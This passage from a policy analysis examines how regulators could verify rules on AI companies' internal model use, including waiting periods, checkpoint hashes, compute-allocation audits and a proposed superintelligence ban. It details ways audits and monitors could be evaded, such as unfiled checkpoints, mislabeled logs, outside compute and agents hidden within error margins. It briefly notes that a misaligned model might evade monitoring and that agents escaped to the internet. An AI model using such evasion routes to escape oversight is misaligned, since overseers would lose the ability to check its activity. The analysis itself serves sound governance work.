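Charnock and colleagues aimed instead to assure outsiders that internal use is safe, and they chose their priorities accordingly. For companies reluctant to answer the full list, they prioritise four questions. These cover which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond, how internal models differ in capability from public ones, what safeguards are in place, and how much of the training pipeline people review. They leave out the question about time without steering. Charnock and colleagues also considered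 asking how many internal deployments were active at any one time and how long each had been running. They judged this a lower priority, but it would be near the top under a tool-only rule.

They take the risks of disclosure seriously. A company that reveals how it divides its compute gives away part of its strategy, and rivals who see a big shift towards internal use may speed up their own. Details of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, to evade it. A company might also examine itself less closely if it has to publish what it finds. They mainly propose publishing high-level summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside assessors through secure channels. That seems right for verification too, since an inspector needs to see the evidence but doesn't need to publish it. A company might still avoid examining itself closely, though,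 because it may be as reluctant to show bad findings to a regulator as to the public.

They propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They accept that outsiders may be unable to verify the reports, but think companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could count against them later. This is plausible while agents are legal. Under a tool-only rule, however, a company that truthfully reported running agents for hours would be admitting a violation. It would have to weigh the certain penalty for that admission against the risk of being caught lying.

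### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a much more drastic bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, it would prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set rules.

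The bill covers purely internal systems. Under its provision on six "precursor" characteristics, traits that could lead to superintelligence, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them, whether internally or externally, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine. The first trait is the capacity to automate AI research and development or greatly accelerate it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others include a system's capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

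The precursor ban is in one way easier to check than a tool-only rule, because it restricts what a model is capable of, not how it is used. An inspector who had the model could test that directly, without knowing whether anyone had ever run it as an autonomous agent. She would still have to find the model, and testers would argue over what counts as greatly accelerating research. The ban would also rule out using such a model as a tool. If a model could run a research project overnight, the company couldn't legally keep it even to complete functions in code. Reason argues that, by the sponsors' own description of today's models, the bill would outlaw systems that leading labs already have.

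The bill would also require companies to file earlier than the state laws do. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would begin immediately and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Afterwards, any company that built or sold such systems would need a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence, even if it sold nothing. Roll Call also reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. The department would therefore learn of a model kept internal mainly through the plan and the charter.

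For enforcement, Sanders and Casar would have the agency monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" for dangerous capabilities, supervise the removal of those capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Their summary doesn't specify what monitoring would involve. The agency might read the companies' reports, or it might test models on the companies' servers and search their logs. Its ability to verify what companies do internally would depend almost entirely on which of these it did.

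The penalties are clearer. Individuals face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations, not just intentional ones. This may help inspectors. If executives could go to prison only for deliberate violations, they would be safer not knowing what their staff were running. Because recklessness is included, they would also risk prison for ignoring a warning about a hidden system. The provision would not help if the warning never reached them.

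The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress of the time. In November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI) should be a priority for the next Congress. Reason points out that the existing bill uses that term once and never defines it. A narrower bill would need a definition, and if that definition depended on what a model had done inside a company rather than what it could do, an inspector would again have to read logs.

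### A company that releases nothing

Suppose a company large enough to be covered by all these laws trains a powerful model in California and never releases it or gives customers access to it. The company runs 5,000 agents day and night to design the model's successor, and it obeys every reporting rule.

Under SB 53, the company would publish its framework and send California a summary each quarter. Officials would learn that it had assessed the risks of internal use and what it had concluded, but not necessarily that it was running 5,000 agents, or any at all. The company would not have to publish a report on the model, because no third party would have access to it.

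New York would receive nothing unless the company developed or operated the model at least partly in the state. If the company opened an office there and used the model from it, New York would list the company on its register and receive the same sort of summary as California. The EU would likewise have no authority over the company until it used the model in Europe, for example through an engineering team in Dublin. EU regulators could then see the company's framework. If their reading of the recital also prevailed, they could demand a Model Report, which would describe how the company used the model to develop other models. That report would be more informative than anything either state would receive, but it would not have to include the number of agents.

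Of the two federal bills, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Department of Energy ask for the code, training data and weights. The department might learn a great deal from them, but it would have to know to ask for them. Sanders and Casar's bill, by contrast, would require a charter and a plan before the company began to build. If the company honestly disclosed a plan to automate AI research, the project would stop at that stage because the model would have a forbidden trait.

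Under the state laws, a company that wanted to hide its agents could keep filing its quarterly summaries and leave out a few sentences. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, it would have to hide what the model can do, or the model itself, including the training run and the chips used for it. That is much more to hide than a loop on an office computer, but a regulator who only reads companies' submissions would miss both.

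## Waiting periods before a new model may be used internally

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic promised that for two weeks after training a new frontier model it would not use that model to help build the next one. This is the closest any leading developer has come to promising not to use one of its own models. The promise sets a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a company gives up some or all internal uses of a model. A waiting period is much narrower than a tool-only rule, but both are hard to check because the company holds all the records.

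### Anthropic's 14 days

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a waiting period for some new models in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). For the first 14 days after training such a model, Anthropic will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the wait an experiment that may grow longer.

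As worded, the waiting period bars Anthropic only from using the new model for capabilities research (work meant to make future models more capable), whether an engineer asks it for a single function or leaves it running all night. From the first day, Anthropic may use the new model for anything else, including safety research, finding security flaws and writing software for customers, and may run it as an agent for these purposes. It may also continue capabilities research with the previous model running as an agent.

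The wording also leaves much for Anthropic to decide. "The frontier" could mean the industry's or the company's own, so a model that beat Anthropic's last one but trailed OpenAI's might not count. The end of training is also unclear. Developers train a model in stages and save checkpoints, some of them already useful, and a promise about the days "after training" might not cover a checkpoint that staff try out halfway through. The commitment does not specify who would check it. METR is the obvious candidate, since Anthropic agreed in October to let it assess the company's models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

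The forbidden use is important, since METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But two weeks is short compared with the company's other delays. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, so the public could wait months for a model that Anthropic had been using to help build its successor since the fifteenth day. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a note from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, opposes holding models back from the public unless the developer also delays internal use and development.

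### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait on the whole industry, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the terms. During the wait, no company could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. As with Anthropic's own version, the rule would not cover older models or other purposes.

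The proposal would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and evaluators with roughly the same access as an employee would verify that each company's controls worked as described. The government could also block an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

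Amodei presents the waiting period as a way to set a limit on recursive self-improvement, which he treats as a spectrum. At the mild end, AI companies have for years used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other end, a future model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. A waiting period bases the limit on the model's age, so nobody has to judge how autonomous the research was. A date would also be easier for an inspector to check than the number of actions a model took between human inputs.

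She would still have to decide which work enhances capabilities. Amodei lists code that filters training data as a mundane use, but cleaner data makes a better model. Safety research is no easier to separate from capabilities work. A method that keeps training stable helps researchers study a model's behaviour, but it also helps them train a stronger model. A company that wanted to use its new model early could describe such a project either way.

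### Anna Wang's rule, step by step

A stricter version avoids most of this argument by barring every internal use except safety testing. Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposes that developers file each checkpoint's hash with an auditor, then wait a set number of days before using the checkpoint internally for any other work. The hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so the auditor can record which checkpoint was filed without receiving a copy.

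Suppose the legislature sets the wait at 30 days. On 1 March the developer saves a checkpoint, computes its hash and sends the hash to the auditor, who records the date. Until 31 March the company may use that checkpoint only for safety testing and further training. Wang does not count further training as internal use. On 8 March the company saves an improved checkpoint and sends the auditor its hash, so that checkpoint becomes available on 7 April. If the company keeps doing this, its staff always work with a model about a month behind the newest one.

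Wang considered pausing training of the next checkpoint as well, but rejected the idea for two reasons. Developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing, since they would lose training time with each one. Better training methods would also accumulate during the pause, and developers could apply them all at once when training resumed.

The rule applies to a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint in it is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. If each checkpoint were instead compared with the one before it, a company could make large capability gains through small improvements without triggering a wait. The rule exempts models below a minimum level of capability so that it doesn't cover harmless ones, and it penalizes developers that wrongly claim an exemption.

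In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model that a newly patched model could counter. A standards or legislative body would then confirm or revoke the exception.

| | Anthropic's commitment | Amodei's proposed law | Wang's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 |
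| Models | Those that advance the frontier | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | Every checkpoint in a covered family |
| Forbidden | Capabilities research | Enhancing future frontier models | All internal use except safety testing |
| Wait starts | After training | After the model is developed | When the auditor receives the hash |
| Who checks | Nobody named | Evaluators inside the company, with an agency able to extend the wait | An auditor holding the hashes |

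Wang's starting figure of ten calendar days looks too low to leave enough time for testing, which is its purpose. That is six to eight working days, while Anthropic's 14 days contain ten. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in 2025, apparently the longest documented access to any recent model at the time. Wang expects the waiting period to grow because some problems take longer to appear, including those involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents.

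### What the hash proves

Changing one number among the billions in a model's weights produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second set of weights with the same hash. If the auditor later receives the weights, she can recompute the hash and compare it with the one on file. A match proves that these are the weights whose hash the company filed and that they existed by the filing date.

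The filing doesn't prove that the checkpoint was new on that date. The company might have finished it a month earlier. But Wang's waiting period begins with the filing, so filing late only delays when the company may lawfully use the model. Her rule removes one weakness of Anthropic's version, in which the waiting period starts on a day that only the company can observe.

The hash cannot show whether the company has used the checkpoint, because running a model does not change its weights. A checkpoint that ran 5,000 agents every night in March would have the same hash on 31 March as one that was never used. The auditor's register also contains only what the company sends her. If the company used a checkpoint it had never filed, it would break the rule, and the auditor could not learn from the register that the checkpoint existed.

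Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, writes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that outsiders cannot now confirm that the system examined in public safety testing is the one in use, or that the transcript of the tests is complete. One remedy Tang suggests is to place the weights in escrow and reveal them on a schedule fixed in advance. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that could show that a particular filed model produced a particular output without disclosing the weights.

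Such a proof would help a company show that an old, permitted model had written a piece of code, but not that the new model had written nothing. A regulator could require a proof for every piece of AI-written research code, so that code without one would look suspicious. But an engineer could still retype the new model's suggestion from another screen, and the result would pass as her own work.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* would have developers file commitments to scaffolds as well as weights. Scaffolds are the programs that surround a model and can turn it into an agent. A system would also need approval before any deployment, including a purely internal one. This would be useful under a tool-only rule because an inspector who found an unfiled loop would not have to argue about its purpose, though she would still have to find it.

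Even an unfamiliar hash would not prove a violation. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a failed check does not show whether the cause was evasion, a memory error or faulty checking software. Companies also adjust their models constantly, and every adjustment creates a new hash, so an inspector searching a developer's servers would probably find hundreds of unfiled checkpoints, nearly all of them abandoned experiments.

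The two activities that Wang permits during the wait could also conceal forbidden work. Developers often train a model by having it attempt long tasks as an agent and adjusting its weights according to its score. OpenAI's agents were in training runs when they reached the internet in May. A company could give its new model a real engineering problem as a training task or safety test, and then keep the solution. The hashes would all be in order, so an inspector would have to follow the model's output after the exercise to see whether anyone used it.

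### How much time a wait buys

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of these waits with a computer model of AI progress. The estimates in the table come from that model and depend on its assumptions. Lifland, who works at the project, gives medians for two milestones and stresses that the uncertainty is high. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports separate runs of the same model for superintelligence, so its figures do not independently confirm Lifland's.

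| Modelled delay to | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed that it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement. His figures for the 14-day wait assume that it lasts throughout the period of rapid progress. The delays are modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which Gould and Bostock observe is only slightly behind the new one. They contrast their result with the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in an earlier essay.

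Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI development to stop, considers the 14-day offer almost too small to discuss. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. Six waits would then total 84 days, and they would cause that much delay only if all research stopped during each one. Lifland views the offer more favourably, calling the 14 days "non-negligible" and worthwhile practice for companies. In his modelling, continued waits would delay dangerous capabilities more than Anthropic's decision to postpone its next big training run by six weeks, which delays them by a median of two or three days.

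Some people who want to slow AI down would rather limit computing power than impose waiting periods. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger favours blocking internal deployment over moving compute away from capabilities research. In response, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Eli Lifland and romeo, 2026) compares waiting periods with a cap on the percentage of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. Lifland and romeo rate the cap as similarly good or slightly better, and say they may well change their minds.

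The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Hubinger mostly has in mind a system that decides whether to block a model by assessing its risks, whereas Lifland and romeo compare fixed rules that operate on their own. Lifland and romeo would ideally have both the cap, for its immediate effect, and the wait, for its long-term and structural benefits, but would support whichever proved much more feasible. It makes sense that a cap works faster, since it takes chips away from researchers on the first day, while a wait initially deprives them only of the newest model's small advantage over the previous one. That advantage grows as progress speeds up.

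The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses a much longer wait, in which companies would do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. Wang traces her proposal to this idea. The project would start with a simpler measure, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company keeps for itself.

An inspector can tolerate some error in measuring a cap but very little in checking a waiting period, an advantage of caps that the comparison of delays leaves out. A company that secretly diverts 1% of its chips exceeds a cap by one percentage point, which does little harm. Under a waiting period, the same 1% could run a great many agents on a model that was supposed to be idle. Both rules require the inspector to know what counts as capabilities research.

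### Which model did the work?

Suppose an inspector visits on the ninth day of a 14-day waiting period and finds the log of an eight-hour run that repaired a training method. The log would prove a violation of a tool-only rule, because it shows an agent at work. To prove a violation of the waiting period, she would have to establish that the company was running the new model rather than an older one. Any use of the new model would be a violation, even completing a single function for an engineer. If a law barred agents only on new models, she would have to establish both that an agent was running and that the model was new.

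Server logs normally record the name of the model that answered each request, but the company assigns the names, so it could log a new model under an old one's name. An inspector with the old model's filed weights could rerun some of the logged requests and check whether the answers match. This is a fair test if the log also contains the settings and random numbers used for each answer, though small differences between chips can change the text. The test covers only logged requests, and it misses indirect help. For example, the new model might have written training examples for the old one, and the improved old model might then have done the research under its usual name.

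Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, proposes that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for internal research. The permitted models would be easier to identify, because their release dates would be public and outsiders could run them and compare their answers with the logs. But a better model hidden on the company's servers would be no easier to find. The rule would also burden companies more than a two-week wait would. Brinton calculates from METR's data that, from late February to late September 2026, the models available to most Anthropic staff were about five points ahead of the public ones on a capability index.

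A short wait is also hard to police because it ends so soon. In 2026 OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about its agent's intrusion, by which time six successive 14-day waits could have come and gone. Random checks need to catch a cheat only once, but they need time to do it. If checks have a chance *p* of catching a forbidden use on any given day, and the company cheats every day for *n* days, the chance of catching it at least once is

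1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If checks have a 2% chance of detecting a violation each day, the chance of detecting it at least once is about 25% over 14 days, 84% over 90 days and more than 99% over a year. A company that secretly ran agents throughout a permanent ban would therefore be much more likely to be caught than one that started using a new model two weeks early. These figures assume that each day's check is independent of the last, but a way of hiding the agents that works on the first day may well work on all the others.

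An advantage of the short wait is that a company would gain little by cheating. If the modelling is roughly right, a developer that consistently ignored the 14-day wait would risk its reputation to reach the main milestones a few weeks sooner. The temptation to cheat increases with the length of the wait, and would be strongest under a permanent ban on agents. Anthropic may keep its promise without anyone checking, but that would be weak evidence of how companies would behave under a tool-only rule.

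Under a permanent ban, an inspector would not have to determine which model was running. Under either a ban or a waiting period, she would need to know about work that never appeared in the logs, and she could not check compliance without some account of what the company's chips were doing.

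## Verified compute disclosures: accounting for a company's chip-hours

The program that turns a model into an agent can run on an office computer, but the model needs AI chips, and every company has a limited number of them. If a company could account for every hour on every chip, no chip time would be left for hidden agents. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that AI companies keep such an account, have an outside auditor check it and publish a summary, which the project calls a verified compute allocation disclosure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how these disclosures would work.

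Dean and Larsen want to slow AI progress by moving chips away from capabilities research. They would let a company run any number of internal agents within its limit. A tool-only rule would be harder to verify with the same account of chip-hours, because the account would have to show that the company runs no agents at all.

Compute is a sensible place to start because chips and their operations can be counted, and only a few companies have enough chips to matter. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders could verify now or in the near future.

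### What the company would log

The account covers all the compute a company uses, so rented chips should count as well as owned ones. The company keeps a database with one row for each workload, such as a training run or a batch of requests to a model. Every row records the chip-hours, chip type and time window. The other fields depend on which of four types of work the row describes.

| Field | R&D | External inference | Internal inference | Monitoring |
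|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Owner of the job | Customer's key or login | Internal key | Owner of the job |
| Model | Not required | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | Code and datasets | Tokens | Tokens | Tokens |
| Transcript | Not required | Yes, with an exception | Yes, with an exception | Yes, with an exception |
| Feeds into training? | Not required | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Links to other rows | Jobs and agents it started; the agent that started it | None | Research jobs it launched | The workloads it monitors |

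Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes. A key is a code that identifies who is sending requests. The exception for transcripts covers "zero data retention", where the company doesn't keep the text of a request.

In Dean and Larsen's sample log, one row shows a job that used an internal key to run a model called m6-preview on Nvidia H100 chips. The job took 45 chip-hours and processed 6.2 million tokens.

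The links between rows are the part of the design closest to what a tool-only rule needs. If an agent started a training run at midnight, the agent's row and the training run's row would each link to the other. An auditor could follow these links from job to job without relying on anyone's description of the work. But an agent that spent the night editing code would leave no link, because it would not have launched a research job.

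Companies use several kinds of chip, and an hour on a new one usually does more work than an hour on an old one. Dean and Larsen would convert them all to a common unit, such as hours on an H100. If a job takes *h* hours on a chip with weight *w*, the share of compute that goes to capabilities research is

(sum of *w* × *h* over capabilities jobs) / (sum of *w* × *h* over all jobs).

The weights assigned to different chips can noticeably change the result. Suppose a company spends 1,000 hours on H100s to serve customers and 1,000 hours on newer chips to do capabilities research. Research makes up 71% of the total if each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, but 67% if it counts as two. The company has a reason to argue for the lower weight, and there may be no single correct weight, because a chip can be much better than an H100 at one kind of work and only slightly better at another. Casper,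 Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities create loopholes. Dean and Larsen would have each company publish its conversion ratios, which would at least let rivals and chip experts object to them. An inspector looking for any agents at all could mostly ignore the weights, since running an agent breaks the rule on any chip.

### Which work counts as capabilities research

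The company next decides which jobs count as capabilities research, using AI to classify some and people to classify others. Dean and Larsen include any job that improves capabilities, even if it also helps with safety. Their central examples are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running internal inference for any of these. Their definition covers work on code that filters training data, which was open to argument under the waiting period that Amodei proposed for the industry.

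Dean and Larsen admit that they can't draw a crisp line between permitted and prohibited work. They think its exact position matters little as long as nobody can gain much capability from the permitted work.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) gives a fuller definition and two requirements for it. Restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress, even if companies rearrange or redescribe their work to fall outside the definition. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is for capabilities.

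Westover and Sheffield point out that counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would be a very simple definition and would pass all three tests. They prefer to leave some work out, so that companies can spend the remaining compute on safety and so that outside access to models spreads power and information. Their exclusions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If auditors found the definition too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping one or both exclusions, and the work would then count towards the limit.

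In doubtful cases, they would much rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, regardless of how the definition classifies them.

The two principles work for a cap on compute but not for a ban on agents. Under a cap, a company loses a little of its research budget when a harmless project is counted against it. Under a tool-only rule, an inspector who treated every doubtful case as an agent would be forbidding lawful tools, and the engineer in the first example might lose her code completions. The principle about small uses causes more trouble. Fifty agents at a large company might use a tiny share of its chips, so a cap could safely overlook them, but an inspector enforcing a ban would need to find them.

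In an August 2026 forerunner to this proposal, the AI Futures Project suggested a way to avoid some of the classification. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and, with limited exceptions, publish all the code and results. A company that used those chips for capabilities research would be funding discoveries that its competitors could use for free. The AI Futures Project would start with a share of about 5%, small enough to be tolerable even if all of it went to capabilities research. Under a tool-only rule, however, no number of secretly run agents would be tolerable, and publishing the results wouldn't show whether a person or an agent had done the research.

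### What the public would see

Dean and Larsen illustrate the published summary with an invented company, shown before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
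| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 1% in the second column is the remainder after the other lines. Customer use that feeds back into training counts as capabilities work, so the capabilities total falls from 66% to 20%. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a stricter cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid self-improvement by AI) by about a year. They published quickly because they consider the issue urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

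The company might publish these figures every two weeks, along with an overview of how they were estimated and audited, an estimated error rate, and an analysis of possible mistakes, including any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they use.

This random sample takes little effort and is a rather good check on persistent cheating. Suppose a company mislabels a capabilities project that uses a tenth of the compute in the sampled pool. The chance that it appears among 30 independent draws is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. A project that used a hundredth of the pool would have a 26% chance of appearing in any one report, but it would almost certainly appear in a year of fortnightly reports. The public would then read a description of it. However, the company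 writes that description, and a project missing from the database can't appear in the sample.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel with penalties for false reports. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, then move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation with real penalties. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check their own companies more carefully to avoid publishing falsehoods. That would be a real gain, given how little the developers knew about their own agents in 2026. It wouldn't stop executives who intended to lie or staff who hid their work from executives, two risks that Dean and Larsen acknowledge.

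### What the auditor would check

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) distinguishes two jobs for the auditor. She must confirm that the company used the chips she can see in the way it reported, and that it has no others.

A company can pass the first check by leaving chips out of its database, because every row the verifier reads may still be true. To find the missing chips, she needs a separate list, which she could compile from purchase records, rental contracts and electricity bills. She must also check the chips that the company reports as idle, which include spares, chips that are out of service and new racks that haven't started work. In the sample disclosure, idle chips make up 7% of the total, which would be 70,000 chips at a company with a million.

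An auditor who doubts that a job labeled as safety research was safety research can open the code and datasets listed in its row and classify the job herself. She can also divide the row's token count by its chip-hours. If the job processed far fewer tokens per chip-hour than similar jobs on the same chips, some of those hours may have gone to unlogged work. The company could hide this by inflating the token count, so she would have to compare the count with the transcripts.

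Internal work booked as customer use is harder to catch, because the chips and the model are real and the entry may even show a real account. The AI Futures Project proposes giving auditors access like a privileged employee's so they can check that the customers are outside the company. It also considers that a company could have an outside firm generate training data with its model and send the data back. To prevent this, the project proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Dean and Larsen's database includes a field with a similar purpose, which records whether a customer's use feeds into training.

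Dean and Larsen worry most about work done on outside compute and mislabeled capabilities research, because both can happen without deliberate deception. Once a company has a target for the share of its compute used for capabilities research, its managers will tend to see borderline projects as safety research and to send awkward jobs to a contractor. Dean and Larsen would therefore have each report state explicitly that the company is doing neither.

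Measurements of the chips themselves could support the audit. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the current a chip drew and detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference. But this monitor treats inference as permitted, so it would not detect agents, which run on inference.

### Why other limits need the same account

Waiting periods and tool-only rules do not mention chip-hours, but Lifland argues that nearly all such limits need an account of the company's compute, unless they are as extreme as switching off the chips. A company can use chips that nobody effectively monitors to do what a rule forbids. Many rules about safeguards have the same weakness. If a law required every company to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, a company could comply on the chips the auditor knew about and turn the monitors off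 on the rest.

He applies this to a rule that delays the internal use of new models. The auditor would have to check that no internal workload was running a restricted model, which means telling internal workloads from external ones. She would also need to check that the company wasn't using a publicly deployed model, its own or a competitor's, for research and bringing the results back inside. And she would have to account for all the compute, because otherwise the new model could be running on chips she didn't know about.

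The auditor could use the compute account to work out where to look for a restricted model, and then identify it with the checkpoint hashes in Anna Wang's rule.

Lifland also explains why the account should cover ordinary experiments as well as the largest training runs. If a rule delayed only those runs, better methods would still accumulate, and a foreign competitor might steal them during the delay. Wang saw the same problem of accumulating methods in pausing training.

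The argument seems right, and it applies at least as strongly to a tool-only rule. An inspector who reads every log on a company's main servers still won't know what happens on chips the company rents elsewhere. But an account of the company's own chips would miss agents that run on someone else's. An engineer could buy access to a competitor's agent with a credit card, give it her problem and paste the solution into her own code. Her company's account would not include the chips used, because they belong to the competitor, and the competitor would log the job as serving a customer. To find the purchase, an auditor would have to read the company's bills for AI services and its employees' expense claims.

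Lifland says he has medium confidence in the argument. Most of these limits require a compute account, but that doesn't mean the account is accurate enough for all of them.

### How many agents fit inside a 6% error?

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their audit could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure.

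The disclosure divides a company's compute into shares, so the figure most naturally means that up to 6% of the total could be missing or in the wrong category. The figure assumes that the additional measures are in place and work as intended. It is a projection for a system that companies would still have to build, and it hasn't been measured in a trial audit. It is also an upper limit, so it doesn't imply that a typical company would be hiding that much.

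Honest mistakes would partly cancel out, since some would overstate capabilities research and others would understate it. But a company hiding agents would put them wherever the audit was weakest, so an inspector has to assume that agents could account for the whole error.

For a company with a million identical chips, 6% is 60,000 chips running day and night. The number of agents that could run on them is

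*N* = 60,000 × *r* / *a*,

where *r* is the number of tokens one chip processes in an hour and *a* is the number that one agent needs in an hour. The row for m6-preview in Dean and Larsen's sample log gives 6.2 million tokens in 45 chip-hours, so *r* is about 138,000. A customer's row, with 41 million tokens in 310 chip-hours, gives about 132,000. Dean and Larsen made up these rows as illustrations, so they give only a rough sense of scale. The value of *a* varies a great deal with the task, because an agent usually rereads much of its earlier work before each step.

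| Tokens per agent per hour (assumed) | Chips per agent | Agents on 60,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.5 | About 41,000 |
| 1 million | 7.3 | About 8,300 |
| 5 million | 36 | About 1,700 |

The computing costs in Anthropic's safety experiment on supervising stronger models provide a separate, rough check. The agents used about $18,000 of computing in 800 hours of work, or $22.50 an hour. Assuming an hour on one chip costs $3, each agent used the equivalent of 7.5 chips, so 60,000 chips would be enough for 8,000 agents.

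These estimates may be low. In the sample log, a model that checks for misuse processes 41 million tokens in 8 chip-hours, nearly 40 times as many per chip-hour as the customer's model. A company that ran its agents on a smaller or faster model could run many more of them with the same chip-hours. Even the lowest estimate in the table is about 1,700 agents working continuously, which could do a great deal of research.

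Using the middle row's figures, the imaginary company that ran 5,000 agents while obeying every state reporting law would need about 36,000 chips for them, or 3.6% of its million, so it could hide them all within the account's margin of error. Fifty agents would need only about 360 chips. To rule out even that many, the account would have to be accurate to within 0.04%, which is more than 150 times better than Dean and Larsen hope to achieve.

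### Enforcing a cap and proving zero

A regulator can allow for a known error when enforcing a cap. If the law limits capabilities research to 15% of compute and the audit could be wrong by up to six percentage points, the regulator can require companies to report no more than 9%. A company that reports 9% would then be using at most 15%, which is within the law. Even without that allowance, a company that reports 15% would be using at most 21%, less than a third of the 66% in the sample disclosure.

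The same approach can't work for a ban, because no company can report less than zero. A company with no agents and one running agents on 6% of its chips could submit identical reports, and an auditor wouldn't be able to tell the two companies apart.

The result assumes the 6% is a share of all the company's compute. If it were a relative error in each line of the disclosure, a reported 15% might really be about 16%, and a cap would be even easier to enforce. But because 6% of zero is zero, the figure would not show how much compute a company could hide while reporting none.

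*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests restricting compute for AI research either to zero or to 10% of what companies spend at the end of 2026. The 10% limit leaves less room for error than it seems to, because it stays fixed while companies keep buying chips. If the 10% refers to a company's total compute, the limit falls to 5% of the total once the company's compute has doubled. That is less than the 6% error, so a company could break the limit while reporting that it did no research at all.

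*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which considers agreements between rival states, also says that verifying only high-level figures, such as the split between training and inference, is unlikely to be enough. The problem is particularly clear for agents, because a company could move from tools to agents without changing that split.

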